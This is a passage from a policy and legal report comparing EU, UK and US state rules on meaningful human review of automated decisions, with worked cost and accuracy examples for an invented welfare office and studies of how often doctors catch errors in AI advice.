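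The most important part of the ruling for reviewers is that the judges looked for human involvement at SCHUFA, where there was none, and did not examine what the bank's staff did with the score. A loan officer's signature therefore does not take the score outside Article 22 if the score determines the outcome in nearly every case. The ruling goes further than the guidelines, under which the answer would have depended on how much influence the loan officer had.

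Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, noted that the CJEU's ruling relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks use the scores, so a lender with evidence that its staff often depart from them could argue that its case is different. The gap in protection arose because one company produced the score and another acted on it. If the welfare office runs its own software, the dispute would probably depend on its own reviewers and not on SCHUFA. Agreement in "almost all cases" is also a poor measure of whether reviewers are thinking, since even careful reviewers rarely depart from a system that is rarely wrong.

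### Uber and Ola: what counts as evidence

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola. It had to decide whether particular reviewers had played a real part in decisions. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal because it suspected them of fraud. Uber said that software had picked out the suspicious activity but that employees in a specialist risk team had investigated and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021.

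The appeal judges held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that anyone spoke to the drivers personally before deactivating their accounts, and it had told the court nothing about the employees' qualifications or level of knowledge. In the Ola case, the court found that the company used earnings profiles and fraud probability scores in automated decisions about drivers' work, and ordered it to explain the main criteria behind them.

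The Uber ruling depended on what the company could prove. The judges did not find that the risk team clicked without reading, and a company with the same team and better records might have won. Nor does the ruling mean that a reviewer must always interview the person, since a payslip can settle some cases, although a fraud allegation cannot. But an organisation that wants to rely on human involvement must show what its reviewers knew and did. A description of their department is not enough, so the welfare office would need more than an organisation chart listing six names.

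The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a much larger case, in which the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers. The Dutch authority worked with the CNIL, its French counterpart, which had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. In a Reuters report published by CNA, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions were usually brief, and that it would appeal. It also said that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

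The Dutch authority counted temporary deactivations, so if the fine survives, the welfare office could not defend a suspension that no one had read by pointing out that it restores the money later.

### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions under which an organisation may make decisions by machine alone, replacing the present "right" not to be subject to such decisions. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. At present, an obvious argument is that automation was not "necessary" for the contract if a person could have decided instead.

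The member states' governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers several changes to the GDPR but does not mention Article 22, so it is unclear whether the governments kept the Commission's wording. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would start once the European Parliament had agreed its position. The existing article applies until the two institutions adopt a change. The Commission's version keeps the word "solely", so organisations would still have to work out how much human involvement is enough, though fewer would face a prohibition if they got it wrong.

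### The United Kingdom's Article 22A

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Regulators had already read this test into the word "solely", and Parliament has now put it in the statute. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

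The consequences of failing the test have become milder in Britain, however. British organisations may now take significant decisions by machine alone, provided that they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main remaining restriction covers sensitive data such as health records. If an office's reviewers turn out to be a formality, it may have broken a prohibition in the EU, but in Britain it has broken the law only if it also failed to provide the safeguards.

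This removes much of the reason to employ people who only sign decisions, which probably makes the process more honest, but it also removes a reason to employ people who read the cases. A British welfare office that uses only wage data could automatically suspend the benefit of the woman with the back pay, tell her so, and have someone read her payslip after she complains.

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained its reading of the new test in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). It expects the reviewer to:

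- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The reviewer should do all of this for every decision, before the organisation applies it to the person. Spot checks do not count, because unchecked decisions remain automated. The work of the people who designed the system does not count either. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part, the kind of evidence Uber lacked in Amsterdam.

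Two parts of the ICO's draft seem too generous. In one example, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful but does not say whether the manager asked the employee why they were late or looked at anything the system had not recorded. The draft also excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's list of the payment cards it accepts. That is reasonable for payment cards, but a welfare office could argue that "suspend if earnings exceed the limit" is also only a rule, and an insurer could say the same of a list like Cigna's. The ICO treats refusing a benefit as a significant decision, but the exclusion applies before anyone considers significance.

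As far as the published record shows, the guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to publish a final version in the summer, with a statutory code of practice to take effect no earlier than 2027. Courts will have to take that code into account. On 30 September the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), still called the guidance "forthcoming" on 13 November.

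### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO also looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools, speaking with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Most believed their tools only supported human decisions. A typical tool uses a candidate's written answers and skills tests to score how well the candidate fits the job. Hiring managers see the scores on a dashboard and choose whom to take forward, which the employers regarded as human involvement.

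The findings in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* contradict them. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager trained to review every application reads the green ones and some of the amber ones, but glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager has every candidate's answers on screen and clicks to reject each one.

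These employers were not a random sample, and the ICO did not publish how many of them had the problem or how many candidates it affected. The ICO also cited a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The survey was by Zinc, a background-checking company that sells services to recruiters, so the figure deserves some caution. The problem is still plausible, because a manager with one vacancy and 500 applications can find a good candidate without reading the lowest-ranked applications.

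The ICO treats each decision separately, so a manager using the same tool can review one candidate meaningfully and another not at all. Employers must therefore either give every candidate a meaningful review or provide the safeguards for automated decisions.

For the welfare office, this can conflict with catching the most errors. Suppose its reviewers approved 9,000 flags unread and spent all their time on the 3,000 that looked most doubtful, giving each 14.4 minutes instead of 3.6. Under the invented formula from the previous section, reviewers who spend 3.6 minutes on every flag catch about 363 of the 1,200 wrong ones. The selective reviewers would catch more if the 3,000 doubtful flags included more than about 475 of the wrong ones, which is plausible if the office can tell which flags are doubtful. But the other 9,000 suspensions would be solely automated. A British office could do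 this openly and offer the safeguards, while an EU office would need a law that allowed it.

### The AI Act: Articles 14 and 26

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the system as well as the decision. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring, pricing health insurance, and granting or withdrawing essential public benefits. A deployer cannot avoid these duties by adding a reviewer, because they apply whether or not a person makes the final decision. The Act does not cover software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so a simple comparison of wages with a limit might fall outside it.

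Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could help an outsider reconstruct what a reviewer did.

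Neither article generally requires anyone to review each case. A supervisor who monitors error rates, understands the system and can switch it off might satisfy both without reviewing any individual case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. A deployer can therefore comply with the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

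These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and benefits, but the EU adopted a postponement on 29 June, as the Society for Computers & Law notes. The new dates, which the National Law Review reported in July, are 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Articles 14 and 26 give the welfare office's reviewers nothing enforceable until December 2027.

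### The Platform Work Directive: Articles 10 and 11

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing drivers and food couriers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 10 allows only a human to decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or to make any other decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

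Article 10 also requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems effectively. They must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss them, discipline them or otherwise treat them badly for doing that job. This protection addresses a weakness in the other laws, under which a reviewer can have full formal power to override a decision and still expect to be punished for using it. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect its workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

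Article 11 gives the worker a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, so a platform cannot avoid the duty by having a person make the final decision. If the platform suspends an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must give a properly substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within another two weeks or, if it cannot, pay compensation.

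If these rules had been in force when Uber deactivated the drivers in the Amsterdam case, the drivers would have received written reasons that day and the outcome of a review soon afterwards. They might still have had to argue over whether a human really made the decision, because the directive does not define how much that person has to do. The directive also does not protect reviewers outside platform work, so a welfare clerk or hiring manager whose employer objects to how often they override decisions has to rely on ordinary employment law.

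### How the texts compare on time, information and authority

| Text | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Not mentioned separately | All the relevant data | Authority and competence to change the decision |
| AEPD | Enough for each decision | Data behind the decision, the system's limits, and relevant data the system left out | Power to alter the outcome, free of pressure |
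| ICO draft | Before the decision takes effect; no duration | Relevant data and factors on which the decision was based | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| AI Act | Not mentioned separately | What the reviewer needs to understand the system and interpret its output | Ability to disregard, override or reverse the output |
| Platform Work Directive | Enough staff for effective oversight | Not specified; competence and training required | Authority to override, with protection from dismissal and discipline |

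All five texts require the reviewer to have authority, but only the directive adds job protection. Their requirements on information differ more than the similar wording suggests. In the invented case, the system used the woman's wage records but not the payslip that explained them. A reviewer could consider all the data "on which the decision was based", as the ICO draft puts it, and still suspend her. The AEPD's version would cover the payslip, because it includes relevant data that the system did not take into account. The AI Act mainly requires the reviewer to understand the system, which is possible without knowing anything about the woman.

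None of the five sets a review time in minutes or a maximum caseload. Legislators do set exact figures when one can fit every case, such as the directive's two weeks for a reply and the AI Act's two people for a biometric match. No single review time would fit every case, since a disputed disability takes more reading than a late tax form. Legislators could still have required each deployer to work out how long its own cases take and staff the review accordingly, but they did not. The welfare office can therefore claim that 3.6 minutes is enough, and nobody has to test that claim until a regulator investigates or someone like the Uber drivers goes to court.

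The British government could act sooner, because Article 22D lets the Secretary of State specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A minister could use this power to rule out reviews that take less time than reading the file requires, or to declare a quick glance at a dashboard sufficient.

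## What do American state laws require of the reviewer?

The United States has no general federal law on human review of automated decisions, so several states have written their own. Colorado's is the most detailed on what a reviewer must do. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with the narrower Senate Bill 26-189 before the 2024 law took effect. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, nine days after its first committee vote, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the Act covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits.

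The Act left many details to the state's Attorney General, whose department filed draft rules in August, revised them in October and adopted them on 19 November.

### Colorado's definition of meaningful human review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines meaningful human review as review by someone the deployer has designated, who must:

- have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision;
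- consider "relevant, available primary evidence";
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not "default to the system output";
- have access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

The reviewer must have authority over the decision itself, so a clerk who can only add a comment for a manager to read would not qualify. But unlike the EU's Platform Work Directive, the Act does not protect reviewers if their employer dislikes how they use that authority.

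The requirement to consider primary evidence goes further than the British regulator's draft, because it covers a payslip in the file even if the system never used it. It is less clear what "available" means. If the woman with the back pay has the payslip at home and nobody has asked her for it, an office could argue that it was not available. On that reading, an organisation could reduce what its reviewer must consider by collecting less evidence.

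The Act does not specify what the training should contain, but it requires developers to give deployers instructions for meaningful human review "where applicable". Those instructions would be an obvious starting point for the training.

The Act's ban on defaulting to the output is unusual because it concerns how the reviewer uses the evidence and authority. The Act doesn't define "default", and a high rate of agreement with the output would not be enough to prove that a reviewer defaulted.

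The reviewer needs only *access* to information about how the system works, and developers may withhold source code, model weights and other trade secrets. A reviewer would therefore learn the main factors behind a credit score, but a company like SCHUFA could still argue that the importance of each factor was a trade secret.

The definition doesn't cover how long a review should take, and the Act gives no figure or method for working it out. Arguably, a reviewer who had no time to read the evidence has not "considered" it, and that seems the natural reading.

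### Who can ask for a review

Under the Act, the affected person can request this review after an "adverse outcome", such as a refusal, a termination or materially worse terms. The deployer does not have to provide it before making the decision. The person can also ask the deployer to correct inaccurate personal data.

The right to correct data would not help the woman with the back pay. Her wage record is accurate, since she did receive the money last month, but the system misinterpreted the payment. Under the Act, people also cannot demand the correction of predictions or scores. She would need a person to reconsider the decision.

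In Colorado, she probably could not insist on that either. The Act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but it applies to a "person doing business in Colorado". According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the cover letter that the Attorney General's department published with its October draft said that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, but encouraged them to comply voluntarily. A private contractor that decided who gets benefits might be covered, although the Act excludes activities related to fraud prevention, and a contractor could try to describe a wage check that way.

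The Act also exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except in their decisions about employment. These organisations include health insurers, so a patient whose insurer refused a claim in the way Cigna allegedly did could not use the Act to get a doctor to read the file. The Act also treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate insurance law on algorithms. Its employment rules cover only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which leaves out drivers and couriers who work as independent contractors.

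The right is therefore most useful to job applicants, employees, tenants and borrowers. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the adopted rules explicitly include loan servicing and debt collection, so the right also applies to people who already have a loan.

### When a deployer can refuse

A deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the National Law Review (2026), the relevant factors under the adopted rules include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, whether it is technically feasible, and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses must support its decision with specific evidence.

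This burden of proof matters because the deployer controls some of these factors. A lender that employs only one qualified reviewer will always be short of them, and if a regulator accepts the shortage as a reason to refuse a review, the lender benefits from not hiring more. A regulator could ask what the review would cost a lender that had planned for it, and compare that with what the borrower stands to lose. A half-hour review at $36 an hour costs $18, and it would be hard to call that unreasonable when the decision concerns somebody's home.

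The rules also set deadlines, which Staney (2026) lists in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters that quotes the adopted text. A deployer has 30 days to tell a rejected candidate what part the system played. If the candidate asks for a review, the deployer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. A candidate who gets the explanation on the last permitted day and immediately asks for a review might not get the result until 75 days after the rejection. By then somebody else may have the job, and the Act does not say what the employer must offer if the review finds that the candidate deserved it.

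According to Staney, AI also "may not assist" in the review under the rules. This prevents an employer from using a second system to confirm the first one's result. It may also leave the reviewer less time to read a payslip, because software can't be used to find the right one among hundreds of pages.

### The presumption that the output mattered

The Act covers a system only if its output "materially influences" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Without further rules, an employer could say its manager saw the score but made up their own mind, and a rejected candidate would have no way to show otherwise.

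The adopted rules put the burden on the employer by presuming that an output influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision and it ranks, scores or classifies a person or makes a recommendation about them. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that an output may also count as an influence if the employer used it to filter or narrow what the decision-maker saw. This is relevant to the British regulator's finding that managers in recruitment barely looked at low-scoring candidates.

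The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Staney lists what the rules accept:

- the person independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- they had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- they had the authority to conduct their own review;
- they had expertise in the subject;
- the deployer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

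In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the person at the top of the list.

This list makes time relevant under Colorado's scheme. An employer whose manager got through 500 applications in an eight-hour day, at under a minute each, would struggle to show that the manager had the time reasonably necessary to analyse them. On the last item in the list, a decision against the output is good evidence that the output did not settle that case, but a lack of such decisions should not count heavily against an employer with good records of what the reviewer read.

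An employer that rebuts the presumption is exempt from the Act's duties for that decision, including the duty to offer a review afterwards. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), published the day before the department adopted the rules, says that Colorado has "no categorical human-review exception". That is still right, because adding a reviewer does not by itself take a system outside the Act, but an employer can now get an exception for a decision by proving that the reviewer actually carried out the review. This seems fair to the candidate, who has already had a real review.

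In practice, the employer is the first to judge whether its evidence is good enough. If it wrongly concludes that the Act does not apply, it will send rejected candidates no explanation, and they may never learn that there was a score they could complain about.

### How Colorado divides fault

If an automated decision leads to a claim of unlawful discrimination under Colorado law, the Act divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's responsibility. A developer is liable only if the system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or otherwise provided for.

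The Act does not create joint and several liability, but it leaves any existing rules for it in place. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%. If the developer is bankrupt and no existing rule makes the employer pay the whole sum, the applicant receives only the employer's $70,000.

This division of fault doesn't include the reviewer, so an employer can't use it to assign 40% of the fault to the manager who clicked "reject", although it can still discipline that manager. The developer's instructions for human review could greatly affect the split. If the developer told employers to read every application and an employer instead had its managers sign lists of names, the developer would have a good argument that the employer was mostly at fault.

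The Act also voids any contract clause that makes a developer or deployer cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts. However, a developer that followed the Act's disclosure rules can still rely on such a clause when a deployer misuses its system. Either company may buy insurance.

Complying with the Act is no defence to a claim under another law, so an employer could review an applicant's case exactly as the Act requires and still lose a discrimination case. These provisions do not help someone whose claim does not involve discrimination. A borrower refused a loan because of a misread payslip would need another legal basis for compensation.

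### Enforcement, objections and the xAI lawsuit

Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act's duties on disclosure, records and review. Until 2030, the Attorney General must usually give a deployer 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if a correction is possible. Deployers that break the law knowingly or repeatedly lose this protection. The legislature gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department would have trouble inspecting many reviews with so little staff, so employers will mostly judge for themselves whether their reviews meet the law.

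The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected that the October draft would leave businesses little time between seeing the final rules and having to follow them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a promise was not binding. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication, a grace period, or staged dates starting with the most important duties, such as human review. It also asked the department to publish an estimate of what the rules would cost.

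These are reasonable complaints, particularly for a small firm that has never recorded how its managers decide. The Chamber also wanted the department to narrow the presumption of influence to match the Act. That argument looks weaker because the Act expressly allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions on this point, though a presumption could still be too broad. A narrower presumption would also leave more candidates trying to prove what a manager was thinking.

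The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), by contrast, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in urging the department to strengthen the rules. One of EPIC's lawyers also testified at the October hearing.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued the Attorney General in federal court to stop the Act, and the lawsuit is delaying enforcement. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has until 17 December 2026, 28 days after the adoption of the rules, to ask for an injunction. Under a court order, the Attorney General cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the judge rules on that request. The Act still takes effect on 1 January, but a deployer that ignores a request for review in January may face no immediate consequence, since nobody else can enforce that duty. The rules become final 20 days after publication.

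### California's privacy rules

California's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the thresholds of the California and Colorado rules "vastly different". Colorado's rules apply if the output influenced a decision, whereas California's apply if the technology replaced the person who would have made it.

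According to Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation*, the Californian rules apply when technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
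- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The information requirement is demanding and, like Colorado's, would cover the woman's payslip. The definition doesn't mention time or require the business to show how long the reviewer spent on a review. It also wouldn't help the woman, because the rules cover only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds.

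If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the rules do not apply. Otherwise, the business must assess the risks of the system, tell people about it beforehand, explain its decisions on request, and generally let people opt out. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

An employer whose hiring manager read work samples and interviewed everyone, as in Colorado's example, would probably fall outside California's rules. Colorado's Act would cover the same employer by default, and the employer would have to produce evidence to be excluded.

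California is stricter than Colorado about simple software. According to the National Law Review, California's rules can cover a basic rule-based system or even a spreadsheet if it replaces human decision-making. An insurer or employer could not avoid the rules by arguing, as Cigna did in court, that its system was not an algorithm.

### California's SB 947 and Arizona's HB 2175

Two other state laws require a person to act before certain harmful decisions, without waiting for the affected person to complain. California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, requires an employer to have a person corroborate an automated output before using it as grounds for discipline or dismissal.

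To corroborate an output, the reviewer must find something else that supports it, which the power to override does not require. Suppose warehouse software reports that a worker was idle for 40 minutes. A manager might check with the shift supervisor and learn that the worker's scanner had broken. Another report from the same scanner would add little corroboration.

A reviewer can find independent evidence for an output and still miss a mistake. A bank statement would confirm that the woman with the back pay received the money last month, but only the payslip shows that she earned it earlier. A reviewer seeking evidence to support the output could stop at the bank statement. Reviewers also have to look for an innocent explanation, which often means asking the person concerned.

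Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, covers health insurers. Before an insurer refuses a claim or prior authorisation because the care is not medically necessary, a medical director must review that refusal individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

A doctor who signs fifty refusals at once has not reviewed them individually, so the law prohibits the practice that former Cigna employees described. The law is less clear about a doctor who opens each refusal separately for a few seconds. It requires independent judgement, which such a doctor could hardly have exercised, but sets no minimum time. The word "solely" also leaves room to argue, as it does in Article 22 of the GDPR, that a glance at one other document is enough.

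### Three legal designs compared

These laws use human review in different ways, which affects what a deployer can gain from a review that is only a formality.

| Legal design | Examples | When a person reviews the case | What a deployer gains from procedural review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the rules | California's privacy rules; Article 22 of the GDPR | Before the decision, if the deployer wants the exemption | Freedom from the duties that apply to automated decisions |
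| Right on request | Colorado's Act | After an adverse decision, if the person asks | The cost of reviewing the few cases in which people ask |
| Duty before an adverse decision | Arizona's HB 2175; California's SB 947 | Before the decision | The cost of reviewing every adverse decision |

We can illustrate how much money is at stake by applying each design in turn to the invented welfare office. If a proper review takes 28 minutes, the best length in the earlier calculation for an office that pays in full for its mistakes, then each review costs $16.80 at $36 an hour.

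With an exemption for reviewed decisions, the office could automate its 12,000 monthly suspensions openly and accept the duties that follow, or pay for real reviews and avoid those duties. At two seconds a case, procedural review takes less than seven hours a month and costs $240. If the regulator accepts the signatures, the office avoids every notice, explanation and opt-out without paying for real reviews. An exemption therefore needs a strict definition of review, which California has, and a requirement that the deployer prove it meets the definition, which Colorado's presumption supplies.

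When the law gives people a right to human review on request, the office gains little by having someone sign the original decision, because it must offer a review anyway. It could still fake the reviews people request. If 5% of the 12,000 asked for one, 600 proper reviews would take 280 hours a month and cost about $10,000, which is the most the office could save by faking them. Its six reviewers have 720 hours between them, which is enough time to do the reviews properly. The office could save money more easily by discouraging requests, for example by making the form hard to find.

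A duty to review every suspension beforehand creates a much stronger temptation to fake the reviews. Proper reviews would take 5,600 hours a month, nearly eight times what the office has, and cost about $202,000. The office cannot lawfully automate the suspensions instead, so it must hire about 41 more reviewers, suspend fewer people or pretend to review. Suspending fewer people may be the best outcome. If every flag costs $16.80 to check, the office has a reason to stop its system from flagging weak cases.

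A duty to review every flag in advance can still protect more people than a right to review on request, even if the advance reviews are rushed. On the earlier figures, rushed reviews catch about 363 of the 1,200 wrong flags before anyone loses money. Review on request catches at most 60, after the loss, if 5% of people ask. It would catch more than the rushed reviews only if about 31% of wrongly flagged people asked, assuming the rate among everyone else stayed at 5%.

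Requiring human review before the decision therefore seems right where people are harmed while they wait for a review, as with benefits, medical care and dismissal. A right to request review is easier to defend for decisions that can be reversed without much loss. Legislators could also combine the two states' approaches, for example by keeping Arizona's duty to review every medical refusal and adding Colorado's list of evidence. An insurer would then have to show what the doctor read and that the doctor had time to read it.

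## How often do reviewers catch a system's errors?

European and American laws mostly regulate the conditions of a review. Legislators seem to expect that a reviewer who can see the evidence and change the decision will usually correct a mistake. Researchers have tested this expectation by showing people wrong outputs and recording what they do. In several experiments, the outputs misled many reviewers, including experts, but staff at one real workplace did much better.

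Three numbers help in comparing these studies. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The *wrong-override rate* is the share of correct outputs that they override. *Combined accuracy* is the share of all cases that end correctly after review. A reviewer who rejected every output would have a perfect catch rate but would also override every correct output, so the catch rate means little without the other two.

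### Dermatologists with an AI adviser

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer, with its sources, from CORA, a system built on a large language model (software that generates text), and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

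A hospital might reasonably adopt CORA on these results. The published counts also show how well the physicians could check it. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, but the physicians still finished with a wrong answer in 67 of them, a wrong-override rate of about 10%. CORA alone would therefore have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, about five points more than the physicians who had its help.

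Chanda and colleagues report a higher figure, 64.6%, for resistance to wrong advice, but it covers only the 48 decisions in which the physician had answered correctly before seeing CORA's wrong answer. In the other 44 decisions with a wrong output, the physician had also started with a wrong answer, and none ended correctly, so physicians caught CORA's errors only when they already had the right answer. They kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did.

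Other studies have found that a person using a system does no better than the system alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors who worked with it showed no clear advantage over the AI alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants made more accurate predictions with an algorithm's recommendations than without them, but remained significantly less accurate than the algorithm.

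### The welfare office with a 50% catch rate

Suppose the welfare office's reviewers catch half of the wrong flags and wrongly cancel 5% of the correct ones. Both rates are better than the dermatologists', and the catch rate is also higher than the 30% that the earlier invented formula gives for 3.6 minutes a case.

| Per month, out of 12,000 flags | System alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions | 1,200 | 600 |
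| Correct flags cancelled | 0 | 540 |
| Correct outcomes | 10,800 (90%) | 10,860 (90.5%) |

The reviewers spare 600 people a month from losing money they are entitled to. They also wrongly clear 540 people whom the office then keeps paying, so combined accuracy rises by only half a percentage point. Correct flags outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so overturning 5% of the correct flags nearly cancels out the benefit of overturning 50% of the wrong ones.

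If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrong-override rate, review improves accuracy only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. For these reviewers, the break-even error rate is 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1%. If the office improved its system until only 8% of flags were wrong, the same reviewers would correct 480 errors a month and introduce 552.

Such an office may still be right to keep reviewing, because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs $1,000, as in the earlier calculation, and wrongly continuing a payment costs $200, because the office recovers most of the money later. The reviewers then prevent $600,000 of harm a month and cause $108,000, for about $26,000 in wages. If each wrongly continued payment cost more than about $1,100, they would do more harm than good even before counting wages. Combined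 accuracy treats the two errors as equal, so somebody has to decide how to weigh them.

The *override rate*, the share of all outputs that reviewers override, would make the office's reviewers look more accurate than they are. They override 1,140 flags, or 9.5%. A manager who knew that 10% of flags were wrong might think this was nearly perfect, even though the reviewers had missed half the errors and 47% of their overrides were mistakes.

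### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice more directly by planting the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

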